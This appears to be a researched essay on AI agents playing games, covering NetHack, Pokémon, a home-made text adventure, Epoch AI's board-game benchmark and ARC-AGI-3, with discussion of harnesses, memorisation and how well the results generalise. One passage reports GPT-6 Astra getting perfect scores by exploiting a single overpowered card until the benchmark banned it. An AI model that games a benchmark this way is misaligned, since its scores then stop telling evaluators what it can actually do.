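Researchers have tried to find out what holds the models back by automating parts of the game. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, wrote 78 small programs for routine tasks such as exploring a level, fighting and escaping, so that the model only had to choose among them. GPT-5 then reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of its games, compared with 3% when it chose every move itself. But across 14 models, average progression rose only from 0.7% to 2.0%. Clumsy handling of individual moves was clearly only one of the problems. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the study and was already a year old.

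Wu and colleagues tried to improve the agent's memory, which it kept in files. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a small open-weight model. Claude Opus 4.6 read whole games and revised how the agent managed its files. In one case, thousands of duplicate entries in the agent's map had buried the useful ones. They then trained a copy of the small model to manage the files, while the original still chose the moves. Progress doubled in Crafter and quadrupled in MiniHack. In NetHack it rose from 0.4% to 1.9%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 with the standard agent. Since Opus 4.6 also rewrote the agent's prompts, some of the gain may have come from better instructions rather than better memory.

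A longer memory helps more when an agent can learn from its own deaths. Fox and colleagues let agents play five games in a row from the same random seed. In the first game, the full log gave GPT-5.6 only a small advantage. After five games, its best result averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and one agent reached 40.8%. Because the seed was the same, some of this gain may come from knowing a particular dungeon rather than NetHack in general.

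On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes this as the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the sturdiest characters, and won in 37,140 turns. This was its third attempt, and it had come close to winning on the first.

Astra wrote the harness itself, and Kenny didn't read the code, although in January Kenny had believed that a model would need a meticulously handmade harness to win. Astra kept its memory in files, used helper programs for the tedious parts, and could consult NetHack's source code. Its one win in three games falls well short of Küttler and colleagues' standard of ten in a row, but two years earlier the best model barely got past the first few levels.

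Astra won once when given files, tools and reference material, but its best game with the standard agent reached only 20.6%. A critic who saw only the lower result might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't plan far enough ahead to win. A single win doesn't show whether the files, the tools or the reference material made the difference.

### Good programmers, poor players

While Opus 4.5 was wandering around Silph Co., people were using it for serious programming. One programmer reported that it could write a thousand lines of good code in a day, with some human feedback and review. Its failures on the stream did not mean it would be useless for long tasks in general, since it was already useful for programming, one of the most valuable kinds.

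The later runs also count against the idea that the obstacles were fundamental. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been stuck in Mt. Moon for a long time, but Opus 4.5 crossed it in about 1,000 steps. Neither this nor Opus 4.7's final win required a new kind of AI. Even the viewers who celebrated the win thought Opus 4.7 was only somewhat smarter than Opus 4.6, and that many small improvements had finally added up.

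The weaknesses could still have been real, because programming makes them easy to miss. Code is text, so the model doesn't have to interpret an image. The files preserve the state of the work, so it has less to remember. Tests reveal many mistakes within minutes, and a person can step in when the model goes wrong. In Pokémon, a person could have saved Opus 4.5 weeks by telling it that the object on the floor was the key card. On this view, Pokémon reveals the weaknesses of models that can do a great deal with the supports programming provides.

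This second view explains more of the evidence, at least for the models of 2025. It explains how one model could be both so good and so bad, and why agents improve so much when they get a searchable log. These weaknesses may not last. Vision improved enough within a few releases that Claude Fable 5 could finish FireRed from screenshots alone. Memory has improved more slowly, although harnesses increasingly compensate for its limits.

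Getting past an obstacle doesn't prove that a model has overcome the weakness that held it up. Opus 4.5 left Silph Co. because it happened to pick up a card after weeks of trying, when most people would have quit. Long stalls also still happen. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft test in which Astra got further than any other AI system, but spent several hours growing potatoes after a monster blew it up.

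## Do the results carry over to unfamiliar games and other work?

A model that finishes Pokémon partly by remembering walkthroughs may do much worse at a game it doesn't know.

### What Claude Fable 5 remembered

In July 2026, qingze repeated the start of Anthropic's vision-only FireRed run with a Chinese fan translation of the game. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on memory of Pokémon games. Using only screenshots and its own notes and summaries, Claude Fable 5 earned the first badge in 1,785 steps, at a cost of $65.40.

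Then qingze read the model's reasoning. At step 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and start a battle. It also planned to walk to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and bring it back. The parcel first appeared in the game 141 steps later. Because the screen was in Chinese, the English names can only have come from training. Much later, Fable 5 recognised a minor trainer by his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he had.

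Telling Fable 5 to ignore its memory made little difference, and qingze doubts that any instruction could do more. A player who used no prior knowledge wouldn't recognise a health bar. Fable 5 did at least treat its memories as predictions and check them against the screen.

The same model in the same harness did far worse at Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese. In three attempts totaling 763 steps, it failed to cross Route 29, near the start of the game, before the money ran out. It had the right destination and worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not climb back up, but it couldn't find a way through. In FireRed, it had crossed the first route in both directions by step 278. According to qingze, this is because Fable 5 remembers FireRed almost line by line and Crystal only in outline.

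That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. It includes only one run of each game, and the better run stopped soon after the first badge. The games also differ in ways other than familiarity. Crystal has coarser graphics, and Route 29 may simply be harder to cross. Crystal isn't obscure either, since Gemini had finished it in 2025 with more help. qingze proposes a better test, which would use a version of the game with an altered map, where a remembered route would send the model the wrong way.

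### What a walkthrough leaves out

A model that knows the plot still has to work out which squares on the screen are walls and how to get a boulder around a corner. Earlier Claude models had read the same walkthroughs and still got stuck in Mt. Moon and Silph Co. In spring 2026, models still did badly at the text adventure Zork, although complete solutions are online. So recall alone can't explain why Fable 5 finished FireRed when its predecessors could not.

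Knowledge that a model remembers or looks up can even mislead it. In later Pokémon games, the Pokémon Center has a red roof and the shop has a blue one. In the version of Red that Claude plays, the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City has a blue roof, and the models at first mistake it for the shop. Karten and colleagues found that giving their agent access to a Pokémon wiki sometimes made it play worse, because the agent found contradictory advice or applied advice meant for another version. They left the wiki out of their harness.

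These examples show that a walkthrough isn't enough to finish the game, but not that the models could have finished without one. A player who remembers the plot can skip much of the exploring because they know where to go next and which errands matter. One viewer thought the first Gemini run got well ahead of Claude largely because Gemini remembered that the way out of Cerulean City was behind a tree on the east side.

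Companies could also have trained their models on Pokémon directly once the streams became famous. There is no evidence that they did, and one viewer argued that Claude had improved too gradually to suggest it. Even if they didn't, finishing FireRed is better evidence that Fable 5 can see and navigate than that it can work out what to do in an unfamiliar world.

### Pokémon and Tuxemon

SpeedrunBench compares famous games with lesser-known ones of the same kind. Fujinuma and colleagues paired Pokémon with Tuxemon to study contamination. Tuxemon is an open-source game with a similar structure that probably appears much less often in training data.

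In this comparison, each model received a recording of a complete run to the first gym, stored as a list of button inputs, and tried to make the run faster instead of playing either game live. The model edited the list, the software replayed it, and the model learned whether the run still reached the gym and how long it took. Each model could do this 200 times.

Across ten models, the rank correlation between results on the two games was −0.18, so the models that did well at one did not tend to do well at the other. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that results on a popular game do not predict performance on an unfamiliar one.

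The data are too limited to support that conclusion. No model improved the Pokémon run by more than 1%, so the ranking depends on tiny differences. On Tuxemon, four of the ten models never produced an edited run that reached the gym. With only ten models, a correlation of −0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. Editing a list of inputs also requires no vision and little of the exploration that live play demands.

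The models also did not consistently do better at Pokémon, the more famous game. The two largest improvements on Tuxemon were 6.9% and 5.9%, well above any on Pokémon, although the starting recordings may have left different amounts of room for improvement.

### A home-made dungeon

Another way to deal with contamination is to write a new game. In April 2026, the blogger derekjames wrote a ten-room text adventure in which the player needs three keys to get out. No model finished it until August, according to *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*.

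The hardest puzzle involves a crank that turns a room some distance away. The player hears grinding through the walls, and a diagram beside the crank changes. Earlier models assumed that the crank only changed the diagram. Claude Opus 5 first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, but went to check and found that it didn't. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock, and went to check that too. On the way back it noticed that a passage had opened, and corrected its theory. It finished in 76 turns, while a perfect game takes 48.

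Opus 5 had to discover the rules as it played, which is the kind of learning that matters to Chollet. A check by derekjames found no hints leaking from one part of the system to another.

The harness did help, though. It made the model state its hypotheses, revise them after each action and keep a map of what caused what, which is much of what a good puzzle solver does unprompted. derekjames had also been refining the harness on this one dungeon for four months and made the last changes the night before. Fable 5 had worked out the crank in two of three attempts but never finished, so the difference between failure and success may have been small.

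### Getting better with practice

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model improves over several games, whereas in the dungeon it has to learn within a single game. The models play Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, in which they can complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI chose it because it is fairly obscure, consists almost entirely of cards and can take a person dozens of games to master.

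Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models did not improve as they practised. Fatigue in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert deals with threats first and loses about 0.6 cards a round. The models rushed towards their objectives and lost about 2.1, while random play lost 3.5. The models also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score.

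According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model now normally plays the game ten times, and its score is the better of the last two games. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares this score with the same model's score when it plays only two games. At the time of an outside audit in July, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, however, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with the extra practice in one setup, and other leading models completed two or three more.

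The models had begun to learn from their own notes, which is direct evidence about intelligence in the sense of learning efficiently. The benefit seems to level off, since playing 18 games helped little more than playing ten. The auditors thought the setup might be holding the models back. Epoch AI partly agreed, but kept the setup simple because it considers organising one's own notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

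Epoch AI also tested people under similar conditions and kept the results of 13 of them. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. The comparison is imperfect because some participants had more experience with such games than others.

Astra's first results were higher still. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that Astra had reached a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card that let it bypass much of the game, including the problem of fatigue. The best human player had found the same trick, but earlier models had used the card without discovering it. Epoch AI then banned the card to measure learning across the whole game, though finding the trick was arguably a good example of learning.

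### ARC-AGI-3 and the speed of learning

ARC-AGI-3 was built around Chollet's idea of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the benchmark's puzzle games, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal, and is measured on how many actions this takes. For a human baseline, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

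The table shows how quickly scores rose in 2026. The spring figures come from ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and the July figures come from The Decoder and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal (2026) describes its setup in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Model | What the model kept between steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
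| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | Notes | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Notes | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Notes | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Notes | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Notes and earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Notes and earlier reasoning | 100% |

Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May but scored 0.18% here. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished FireRed and proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8%. If finishing Pokémon took a general ability to figure out new games, both models should have done much better. These results are stronger evidence than the Crystal run that success at Pokémon doesn't carry over automatically.

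Part of the gap came from the harness, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the official harness. Sol's overall score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder. That is about five times 7.8%, rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so OpenAI must have started from a different baseline, and the two figures aren't directly comparable. NVIDIA (2026) reported an even larger gain for Opus 5, which went from 30% to 100% inside NVIDIA's own agent system.

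Vision may account for some of the rest. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in text. People took fewer steps than models in the original games, but not in the text versions. The translations were inexact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that the original games partly measured how well a model reads a grid.

By September, the models needed less experience than people did. When Astra's earlier reasoning was preserved, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. Astra described the games to itself in its own compact notation, writing a planned move as "extend8 to3", for example.

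For anyone who thinks of intelligence as efficient learning, this is much better evidence than a finished game of Pokémon. But Chollet's definition also takes into account what a system knew beforehand, and counting actions in a new game doesn't measure how much practice with similar puzzles a model had during training. Outsiders can rarely find out. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as generally intelligent, and points out that the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals.

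### Does skill at Pokémon battles predict other abilities?

Karten and colleagues looked for a statistical link between skill at Pokémon and other abilities. In the second track of their competition, agents fought Pokémon battles against each other. Both players choose their moves at the same time, without knowing everything about the other's team, and luck plays a part. An agent's rating is its estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

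Models that do well on one standard benchmark usually do well on others. Two underlying factors explain over 90% of the variation in 83 models' scores on 49 benchmarks. Karten and colleagues added battle ratings for 16 of the models. The rank correlations between these ratings and the other benchmarks averaged 0.45 in absolute value, and the highest was 0.77. The two factors explained only 27% of the variation in battle ratings. Karten and colleagues call battling "nearly orthogonal" to the standard benchmarks, meaning almost unrelated.

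That is too strong. With 16 models, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction, on average, between battling and an unrelated benchmark. An average of 0.45 suggests a moderate relationship. The 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks because it is the highest of 49 correlations.

There are several possible reasons why the correlations aren't higher:

- Battling may require a distinct ability, such as reasoning about an opponent's hidden options. Most benchmarks consist of separate questions, whereas in battles weaker models made a small mistake and then compounded it. If so, battling should correlate better with games like poker.
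- It may be a narrow skill that depends on knowing which moves and teams work well. Then it would predict little besides Pokémon battles.
- The ratings may be noisy, which lowers any correlation. Repeating the battles would show how much the ratings change by chance.
- The harness may have affected some models more than others. It turned the battle into text and could search a few moves ahead, with the model judging the resulting positions. In the competition, language models often ran short of time and either switched to simpler methods or lost. A slow model could therefore look worse at strategy than it was.

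The published correlations don't show which of these explanations are correct, and several may be true at once. The correlations also cover only battles, while most of the models' trouble on the livestreams was with navigation and memory.

The competition shows that battling well doesn't require general intelligence. The top entries all used specialised neural networks or search programs. Foul Play, which won one of the two formats, looks ten or more turns ahead and guesses the opponent's hidden team from statistics about what people usually play. The strongest of the organisers' own neural networks could compete with top human players. None of these systems could write a letter or find its way out of Mt. Moon. So a language model's loss to them is only weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence, as a person's loss to a chess program would be.
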